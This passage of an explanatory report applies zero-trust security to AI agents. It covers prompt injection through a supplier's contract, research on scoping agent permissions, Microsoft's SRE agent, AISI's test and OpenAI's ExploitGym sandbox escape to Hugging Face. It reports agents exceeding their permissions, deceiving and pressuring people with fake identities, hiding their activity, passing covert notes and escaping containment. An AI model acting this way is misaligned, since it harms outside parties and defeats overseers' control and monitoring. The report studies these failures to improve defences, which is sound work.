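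Six of the table's nine features carried over, which supports the critics on tools, but that count is a poor measure of importance. A product from 2014 provides a better test. APNIC's *Is zero trust living up to expectations?* (2022) describes distributed firewalls that let an operator write rules for any pair of virtual machines (software computers that share physical hardware) and block all other traffic between them. Their makers called this zero trust. The firewalls made perimeters about as small as a network allows, but they could not evaluate each transaction because they could use only what was visible in the traffic, and encryption hid much of that.

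Suppose such a firewall lets a payroll website query the payroll database. An intruder who takes over the website can request every employee's record, and the firewall allows each query because it comes from the right machine. If the database also requires a short-lived ticket for the user whose record is requested, as Google's BeyondProd does, most of those queries fail. Both systems have a small perimeter around the database, but only the one with tickets blocks these queries, so the defenders are right that zero trust involves more than shrinking perimeters.

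The idea of checking both users and their devices predates 2010. In the 1980s, Kerberos required users to prove their identity to each service, and Bellovin's 1999 design could reject a computer whose certificate showed that it lacked a patch. BeyondCorp's achievement was to apply both kinds of check across a large company and to keep re-evaluating the devices.

That achievement took years of work on inventories and personnel records, which is why the dispute matters to a buyer. *Random Thoughts on Zero-Trust Architecture* asks why organisations that failed to collect the necessary information years ago would collect it now. Chubirka says that zero trust needs a single, well-established source of authority for identity. A company without one can still buy smaller perimeters, which will limit how far an intruder spreads. But its gates will still allow or block traffic based on addresses and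 ports, because the company has no reliable record of who should have access to what.

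## AI agents with accounts and permissions inside company networks, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to complete a task, often over many steps. Companies now let agents use their mail, files, source code and cloud systems, either through separate accounts or through the accounts of the employees they work for. A zero-trust system can check these accounts as thoroughly as any others, but the checks help only if the identity of the user and device predicts what the user will do. For employees it usually does, because someone who logs in to work for the company is normally still working for it an hour later. An agent, however, can start following someone else's instructions between one request and the next, while using the same account on the same machine.

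This can happen through prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them. Language models have no built-in way to distinguish their user's instructions from instructions inside a document.

### Hostile instructions in a supplier's contract

Suppose an accountant at the imaginary company has an AI assistant that can read shared files and send email with the accountant's permissions. The accountant asks it to summarise a supplier's new contract. An attacker has hidden in the contract a line that instructs AI assistants to find the list of customers' bank details and email it to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction, and the company's policy engine checks each request.

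| Check | What the policy engine finds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | A valid token, issued after the accountant's two-factor login | pass |
| Device | A company server with current patches | pass |
| Permission to open the contract | The accountant has it | pass |
| Permission to open the bank details | The accountant has it, for paying refunds | pass |
| Permission to send email | The accountant has it | pass |

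Under the scoring system described earlier, these requests would earn all 100 points during office hours. Tracking recent behaviour might not help, since one file and one email are normal for a morning's work. If the assistant had its own account, the logs would show that it, rather than the accountant, had sent the file, but the email would still go out unless the new account had narrower permissions.

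Limits on what the assistant can do would reduce the harm without anyone having to detect the hostile text.

| Limit | Effect on this attack | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant can open only the contract | The bank details stay out of reach | It could email the contract to the attacker |
| The assistant cannot send email during a summary task | No file leaves by email | The summary could be false |
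| Email can go only to company addresses | The attacker receives nothing | A colleague could receive a misleading message |
| The accountant approves each message | The accountant can stop the email | The accountant may approve it without reading it |

None of the limits in the table prevents a false summary. The assistant could report that the supplier has a new bank account, and the accountant might then pay the attacker, even though neither the assistant nor the accountant had broken a rule.

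In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured the effect of limiting agents' permissions. The study treated a model choosing an action outside its task and a service carrying out that action as separate events. It used 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and five small models running on a local computer. After a model read hostile text, the test software recorded its next request and submitted the same request under four access systems. One accepted a broad credential for any action, and the other three allowed only the actions and resources the task needed.

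The models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading the text, and 2,054 of these were requests outside the task. With the broad credential, 1,649 of those requests succeeded, and the rate of harmful actions ranged from 8.9% of decisions for one model to 37.8% for another. Each of the three narrower systems kept that rate at zero and blocked no request that the task allowed.

The design almost guaranteed the figure of zero, because a researcher had written the correct permissions for every scenario in advance. The experiment still shows that narrower permissions can prevent harm even when the model is just as easily misled. It does not show how a company would write such permissions for tasks it has not anticipated.

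### NIST's questions, 2020 and 2026

NIST anticipated part of the problem in 2020, when Rose and colleagues described how software agents should authenticate themselves in a zero-trust system as "an open issue." They were referring to automated security software, which they warned an attacker might trick. Such software might need only an API key to do work that requires a two-factor login from a human administrator.

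NIST returned to the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that consists largely of questions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. They also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and what could limit the damage after a prompt injection. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk that November on the next steps.

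NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on those responses, describes companies repeating old mistakes. Employees share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents long-lived API keys, which work for anyone who copies them and often sit unprotected in configuration files. NIST advises giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against relying too much on human approval, because people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

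### Permissions for one task

Companies usually apply least privilege by role, because nobody could rewrite an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can do this for agents, because an agent's task arrives as text and the software can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is, but NIST points out that it may find forgotten credentials elsewhere or exploit a software flaw to gain more access.

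*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to apply least privilege. In the contract example, the company could limit which tools the assistant has, whether the current step may use them, which file or recipient it may name, how much of a file reaches the model, and what the assistant may pass on to another agent. These limits are difficult to derive from an ordinary sentence, because a request to "sort out the supplier's invoice" might mean reading, correcting or paying it.

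Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, tested a system that turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate listing what the agent may do. The agents completed no unsafe actions in 306 full trials. The system still accepted unsafe requests at rates between 9% and 27%, but these produced only drafts that nobody sent or carried out. Stricter processing stopped the system from accepting unsafe requests but made the agents substantially less useful. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main remaining difficulty is making the certificates precise.

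### A check at every tool call

An agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that send email or make payments, so a company can put an enforcement point in front of each tool. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes such a system. The model proposes an action, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token for it, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

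In one example policy for a bank account, an agent that wants to send money must state a permitted purpose, such as paying a bill, and must already have permission to check the balance. The agent then receives a token that works for one payment and expires after 30 seconds. The model supplies the stated purpose, so it is not evidence that the agent is acting honestly. It only prevents the agent from using the token for a different purpose.

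The policy engine also checks where the recipient's name came from. The system records whether each value appeared in the user's request or another trusted source, or only in untrusted material such as documents and web pages. It refuses a payment if the recipient appeared only in untrusted material. The same rule for email addresses would have blocked the message in the contract example. The payment rule would also block a legitimate request to "pay whoever is named on this invoice", unless the company had marked that field of the invoice as trusted.

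Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two public collections of attacks, one with 949 cases and the other with 1,054. No attack succeeded against agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Across the tests, protected agents under attack completed the user's original task at rates within 4.18 percentage points of those for unprotected agents.

The researchers ran each test only once, and they wrote the policies themselves for a known list of tools. A company would have to write policies for its own tools and keep them correct, and Wool's firewall studies suggest that errors will increase as the rules multiply. One part of the system searches a policy for dangerous combinations, such as permission both to read sensitive data and to send messages outside, but it cannot detect that an administrator has trusted the wrong source.

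### Monitoring behaviour while the agent runs

Attestation normally means proving which software a machine is running. Google's BeyondProd uses this kind of evidence to check that a program came from reviewed code. But a prompt injection does not change the agent's program, so a hijacked agent would still pass this check.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting to an agent's behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, is for shared research computers, where an agent working on one project often inherits access to all of its user's projects. Each job has a signed profile listing the files, network addresses and programs the agent may use, and how much data it may move. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. If the agent goes outside its profile, the verifier can slow the job, cut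 off its access to storage, suspend it or end it.

On real hardware, AEGIS detected four types of attack in all three trials of each, after a median of about half a second. The delay depends on the reporting interval, and it rose to five seconds when reports came every ten seconds. Between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the machine before detection, which is a tiny part of a research dataset but enough for a password or a key. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, but with so few actions the true rate could be as high as 7%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as good as the profile, because AEGIS does not treat an action as a violation if the profile allows it.

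### Authority passed from agent to agent

An agent may delegate part of its work to another agent, which may delegate again. The account that sends a request to a database may therefore be several steps away from the person whose authority it uses. A common proposal is to narrow permissions at each step. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol in which the person or system that starts the work signs a block setting the maximum permissions, budget and number of steps. Each agent that delegates adds its own signed block. If a block would widen the permissions, the credential fails verification.

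Not every design enforces this. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested a prototype on a fictional healthcare claim passed between four parties. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks but missed one because it did not check that permissions narrowed along the way. In a separate test, an authorised intermediary used a shared key to change the permissions and produce valid evidence for the altered version. As in the SolarWinds and Microsoft cases, the checks accepted anything signed by the holder of the key.

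A credential can also become unsafe after an agent has passed it on. Suppose agent A delegates to B and B to C, then an attacker hijacks A. C's credential is still valid, but C may now be following the attacker's instructions. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, give a mathematical model that reduces C's permissions once the hijacking is detected. C might still be allowed to read a file but no longer to change it, while agents working on unrelated tasks continue as before. Khan and Syed report no measurements, and their model relies on another system to detect the hijacking.

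### Microsoft's operations agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal describe four failures, none involving an attacker, that led the company to redesign the agent.

- During an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub token expired. The agent studied its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, persuaded a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later use.
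- The agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for doing so. It uploaded the image to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It found a customer's secret credential in a code repository, quoted it in a report, and stored it in memory with a note never to use it.
- It was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. When the logging service failed after the third, it relied on its memory of a similar case and shut the machine down anyway.

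At first, the agent's control software, its credentials and the code it wrote all ran on the same machine. Microsoft moved the agent's tools and code into a separate virtual machine that holds no real credentials, so an attacker who takes control of the agent finds none there to steal. When a program there needs to log in to GitHub, for example, it receives a substitute that is useless by itself. The program sends the substitute with its request, and a proxy outside the virtual machine replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. Each substitute works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

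This would have prevented the GitHub failure, but not the shutdown, in which the agent used permissions it legitimately had. Microsoft currently lets the agent read data without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. The engineers consider this safe but crude, because it treats restarting a test machine like restarting a critical one. They are building a separate guard that will assess the operation, the target and the evidence for acting. They also say they recently closed a gap that let the agent perform a blocked action with a different tool.

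Microsoft's *Security overview* overstates the design's protection when it says that credential theft is "structurally impossible". SecurityV0 (2026) reports that in April 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw that Yanir Tsarimi of Enclave AI had found in the same agent. Anyone with a free Microsoft cloud identity could watch another customer's agent run commands and see their output. In Tsarimi's test, that output included credentials for live web applications. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. One-use substitutes could not have hidden a password that a command returned as data, and in August the company was still testing a filter for such secrets.

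According to the documentation, when the agent lacks permission for an operation, it can ask the user for approval and then act with the user's credentials. This keeps the agent's own permissions small, but it depends on the kind of human approval that NIST warned about.

### The AI Security Institute's open internet connection

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using agents based on seven models. The agents ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

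AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Most were part of one long sequence by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 independent failures.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly objected to the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

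A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI had opened the internet connection for downloads, but the agents could also use it to create accounts and contact strangers. They did not escape from the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, because the agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise. Bhushan distinguishes it from a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it, as happened in other tests that year.

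AISI says the agents overstepped because they were trying to complete a hard task. Nobody had injected hostile instructions, but nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where the task was solvable as intended. AISI cannot yet say when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It now plans to set detailed restrictions on internet access, monitor tests while they run, and limit in advance what an agent could do if it went beyond its task.

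### Nothing like patch status for a model

A program can check a laptop's patch status in seconds, and installing a missing patch fixes a known problem. There is no agreed measure of a model's trustworthiness that companies can use in the same way when deciding what an agent may access.

A model's version number is not enough to predict how an agent will behave, because the same model can act differently from run to run. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Benchmark scores are not enough either, because they depend on the tasks and attacks that the testers chose. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of power systems, vehicles, supercomputers and communication networks, found that all four fields lacked standardised tests of whether agents are trustworthy. *Authorization Architectures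 for Tool-Using AI Agents* found no agreed criteria for evaluating the permission systems around agents. It recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give each AI agent a trust score that starts at 0.8. Every refused or abnormal action cuts the score by 30%, and every normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8, the level that their example policy requires for payments. After three refusals in a row, the score is 0.27 and the system isolates the agent. When the researchers tried 23 different settings, isolation came after anything from one to ten abnormal actions, so the result depends heavily on the settings chosen. The score also reflects only behaviour that the system recognises as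 abnormal, so a hijacked agent's score would rise if it made only permitted requests.

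## Sandboxes for AI systems and the assumption that the boundary holds, 2026

The testers gave the agents in AISI's test an internet connection. In the same month, agents at OpenAI reached the internet from sandboxes that OpenAI had designed to keep them offline, then broke into another company's systems. A sandbox, like a firewall, relies on a boundary, and OpenAI's boundary had weaknesses that firewall administrators had known about since the 1990s.

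### A perimeter facing the other way

AI developers need sandboxes because training and testing a model often involves running code the model has just written. A test of hacking ability also requires the model to attack something, and the developer wants the attack to stay inside the test. Like a company with a firewall, the developer relies on the boundary and accepts weaker checks behind it, though in this case the danger comes from inside the boundary.

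| | Company perimeter | AI sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the threat starts | Outside | Inside |
| What needs protection | The machines inside | Everything outside, including the developer's other systems |
| Traffic that matters most | Incoming | Outgoing |
| Who looks for gaps | Strangers, from outside | The model, from inside, for as long as the run lasts |

The imaginary company's packet filter would barely contain an AI agent in a sandbox, because it let in replies to any connection opened from inside, and the agent could open one itself. A sandbox needs to apply the fail-safe default to outgoing connections, blocking each one unless a rule permits it.

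An ordinary program in a sandbox, even a malicious one, does only what its code specifies. A capable model can examine its surroundings, work out what the boundary consists of and keep trying new ways through it. In a hacking test, the developer has asked the model to use these same skills.

A sandbox with no connections would be safer, but agents often need to install software packages. Developers therefore allow a connection, such as one to an internal service that supplies packages to every sandbox. If agents can also write to that service, they can use it to exchange messages between any two sandboxes, even if the sandboxes are otherwise sealed.

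### OpenAI and Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off many of the safeguards used in its public products so that the results would show the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own virtual computer, and OpenAI did not intend agents to reach the internet or communicate with agents on other tasks.

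They could reach Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, which OpenAI hosted internally. The service had internet access so it could fetch packages. According to the technical report OpenAI published the same day, many runs logged in to it with one shared credential.

In May, agents in training started leaving notes for one another in the package service. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July, and OpenAI found that someone had taken administrative control of it. The company rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential from new runs and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of the response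 did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

By 8 July agents had regained internet access through previously unknown flaws in the same service. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrative access across several server clusters in under 13 hours. On 19 July agents also gained administrative control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of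 the test did not include.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. It had reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to the TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside the company on 19 July, and staff connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. The alert came 54 days after the agents first reached the internet in May and 11 days after they got back onto it in July.

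OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed the package service from the research environment, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes. Its new rules limit outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another system, although some may use a service that holds copies of web content. Separate network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster enforce these limits. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

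OpenAI also now requires monitoring of the reasoning that its more capable models write out whenever they use tools in training or testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. The two steps total an hour, compared with the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in there. However, the company already knew the details of the incident when it tested the monitors, and people had seen earlier warnings without stopping the agents.

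Willison (2026) reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its AI model, Claude, had broken into real organisations' systems. The incidents happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left internet access on.

### The four assumptions, tested on this case

The perimeter model assumed that all traffic passes through the gate, and at OpenAI the traffic behind the Hugging Face break-in largely did. The agents left through the package service, which was an approved exit, whereas the worm at Davis-Besse had used a line that bypassed the firewall. OpenAI mistakenly treated a sandbox as cut off from the internet when it could reach a machine that was connected. Heat-ray's method of following arrows from one machine to the next would have shown the danger, but only if someone had drawn an arrow for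 what the service could do if an agent took it over. Cheswick's team had allowed for such a takeover of its own outer gateway machine in 1990.

People build sandboxes because they do not assume that insiders are benign, but OpenAI's test environment depended on the agents' good behaviour in places. Agents could write to a service that they needed only for downloads, and the design relied on agents with separate tasks working separately. Agents were most likely to look for a dishonest way to succeed when they could not solve a task honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved.

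The agents also trusted one another too readily. One noted that it should not harm real systems and paused, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and a few argued against particular tactics. Developers can't rely on such refusals for containment, because one willing agent could share its discoveries with the rest.

Sharing the credential repeated the error of Berkeley Unix's trusted-host lists, which used location as proof of identity. The credential could show that a request came from a research run, but not which one.

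The package service also could not distinguish a note for another agent from ordinary stored data. In the 1990s, employees hid connections inside DNS lookups, but their managers could tell them to stop. OpenAI's agents worked out their own disguises and invented another after the company removed the first set of notes.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

Testing is an extreme case, because the developer removes safeguards and asks for an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, covers the more common case of agents doing ordinary work for customers. It divides the risk into three kinds. A user may direct the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness. The model may do something harmful that nobody requested. Finally, an outsider may attack the agent through the tools, files and networks it uses, for example by prompt injection.

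Anthropic places its defences in the environment where the agent runs, in the model itself, and around the outside content the agent reads. Training and filters make a model less likely to misbehave, but only the environment puts a hard limit on what it can reach. That limit is tighter in some products than in others.

| Product | Where Claude's code runs | What it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
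| claude.ai, the chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | None of the user's own files |
| Claude Code, for programmers | The user's machine, inside a sandbox | It can change files in the project folder, with no network access by default |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Mainly the folder that the user selects |

One reason to limit the damage a failure can do, as well as the chance of failure, is that agents now have more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. If better training cut the chance of a serious failure to a tenth of what it was, but new permissions made the worst failure 20 times as damaging, the expected damage would double despite the more reliable model.

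The chance of failure never reaches zero. In one prompt injection benchmark, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. Human approval is an unreliable safeguard, because Claude Code users approved about 93% of the requests they saw and paid less attention as the requests multiplied. An automatic reviewer that replaced many of these approvals still missed about 17% of the actions in which Claude overstepped.

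In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences had little to detect because the request came from the legitimate user. Keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach, or blocking the outgoing connection, would have prevented this however the model interpreted the request.

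Another case shows how an outgoing filter can fail while following its rules. Cowork has to communicate with Anthropic's servers, so its filter allowed that destination. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account, and the filter let them through because the destination was permitted. Anthropic had been treating approved addresses as safe, but approving an address permitted everything the service there could do. The filter now also checks that a request carries the token issued for that session. Google made the same move from location to identity with BeyondCorp.

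Anthropic found that the standard components, such as the software that runs virtual machines, held up, while the parts it wrote itself failed. It therefore advises companies to be wary of building their own components. It also acknowledges a drawback of isolation, which is that customers' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs instead, but these arrive only after the events have happened.

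The account describes particular failures frankly but does not report how often the boundaries were tested or how often they held. Anthropic also argues that a tight perimeter lets a company relax its oversight of the agent, and it offers a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. This argument deserves caution, because companies relaxed in the same way behind their firewalls. It is sound only as long as nothing valuable shares the container with the agent and somebody would notice if the agent got out.

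### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

Many security specialists think the AI laboratories neglected ordinary precautions. The blog post *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026) summarises CSO Online's October 2026 interviews with half a dozen of them, who rejected the idea that the year's escapes were cases of machines going rogue. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believed that a freely available model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with the right tools. He thought the incident surprised people only because they had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were better.

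Keirstead told The Stack that agents should have had to request packages from someone outside the sandbox, who would place them in a read-only location. He also pointed to the data diode, a device that physically limits information to traveling in one direction, and described it as standard in high-security tests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once audited the kind of systems nuclear plants use, told Booth that access to a package service meant the environment was not truly sealed off. She said nuclear plants often disconnect critical systems from the internet altogether. They have not always succeeded in isolating them, as at Davis-Besse.

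The opposing view is that no sandbox will hold for long against a model that is good at finding flaws. Schneier (2026) says in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that it won't work, and quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which the model GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to convince the tester. The tester concluded that a standard virtual machine exposes too much to attack, including through harmless-looking features such as a display. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out before, and that the company could not patch everything a creative AI might do. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network supported stronger containment but wanted people to prepare in case even best practice falls short.

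This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that standard components held. But Anthropic was describing products in everyday use, where most agents have no reason to attack the virtual machine, while Trail of Bits was testing a model with specialist hacking skills. A company running an office assistant can give more weight to Anthropic's experience, but a laboratory testing hacking ability should plan for the Trail of Bits result.

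OpenAI's incident offers evidence for both sides. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, as the doubters would predict. A separate network control then blocked its attempt to reach the internet, and it got out only through the package service. A read-only store of packages with no internet connection of its own would probably have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, even after the virtual machine was compromised. Installing patches promptly would not have stopped them, because the flaws that let them out were unknown at the time. It might have helped on 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's research cluster partly by using a flaw that was already public.

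On balance, the practitioners explain the July 2026 incident better than the doubters do. The doubters' argument is mainly about stronger models, and one incident cannot refute it. OpenAI said it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, which suggests that a boundary's builders may not be able to tell whether it is good enough.

The cryptographer Matthew Green set out to judge the dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He severely criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing a weeks-old flaw in the operating system beneath it, and he reports that agents kept getting out. In September an agent was in contact with a remote chatbot, evidently through a gap in the new controls. This time OpenAI caught it and paused training of its latest internal model.

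Green warns of a further danger outside the laboratory. In a passage that Willison quotes, he notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache, and these changed what other agents did. Personal assistants could likewise pass hostile instructions to one another through email, Slack and shared documents, which he compares to the ingredients of a worm. A sandbox around each assistant would not prevent this, because the assistant's job is to read and send messages.

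### Lessons that transfer, and the evidence that is missing

Several zero-trust practices apply to sandboxes with little change. Each run can have its own credential, as each Cowork session does, so that staff can trace a request to one agent and cut that agent off without stopping the others. Revoking a credential is not always enough. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet two days later.

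OpenAI's package service, which sat behind the credential, mattered more. It worked like one of NIST's implicit trust zones, where nobody checks what happens after a request gets in. A safer design would assume that an agent will eventually control any service it can reach, and would give that service no access that the agent should not have. It would also prevent one run from reading what another has written.

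Monitoring inside the boundary is also useful for AI sandboxes, since OpenAI's earliest warnings came from there. Somebody needs the authority to stop a run in response to those warnings. Agents also need limits on what they may do with the systems they are allowed to reach, because a sandbox does not control how they use a permitted connection. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of an agent with permission to use a reservation system but no restriction on whose reservations it could act on.

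Zero trust does not specify how strong a sandbox has to be. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that there is no way to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as calling for AI systems with "limits we can test".

Tests of whether a sandbox holds would have to be very large. If agents make 300 independent attempts to escape and all fail, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a laboratory that runs 100,000 tests could expect up to 1,000 escapes. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 attempts, all of them failures, and it would have to repeat them for a more capable model.

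Layers of defence would reduce the burden, but by less when they fail together, as at Target. If three layers each failed 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three would fail together in 0.1% of cases. If one shared weakness defeats all three 2% of the time, they fail together at least 20 times as often. No laboratory appears to have published measurements of how often its layers fail together. Escape attempts are not independent either, because when agents can exchange notes, only one of them needs to find the way out.
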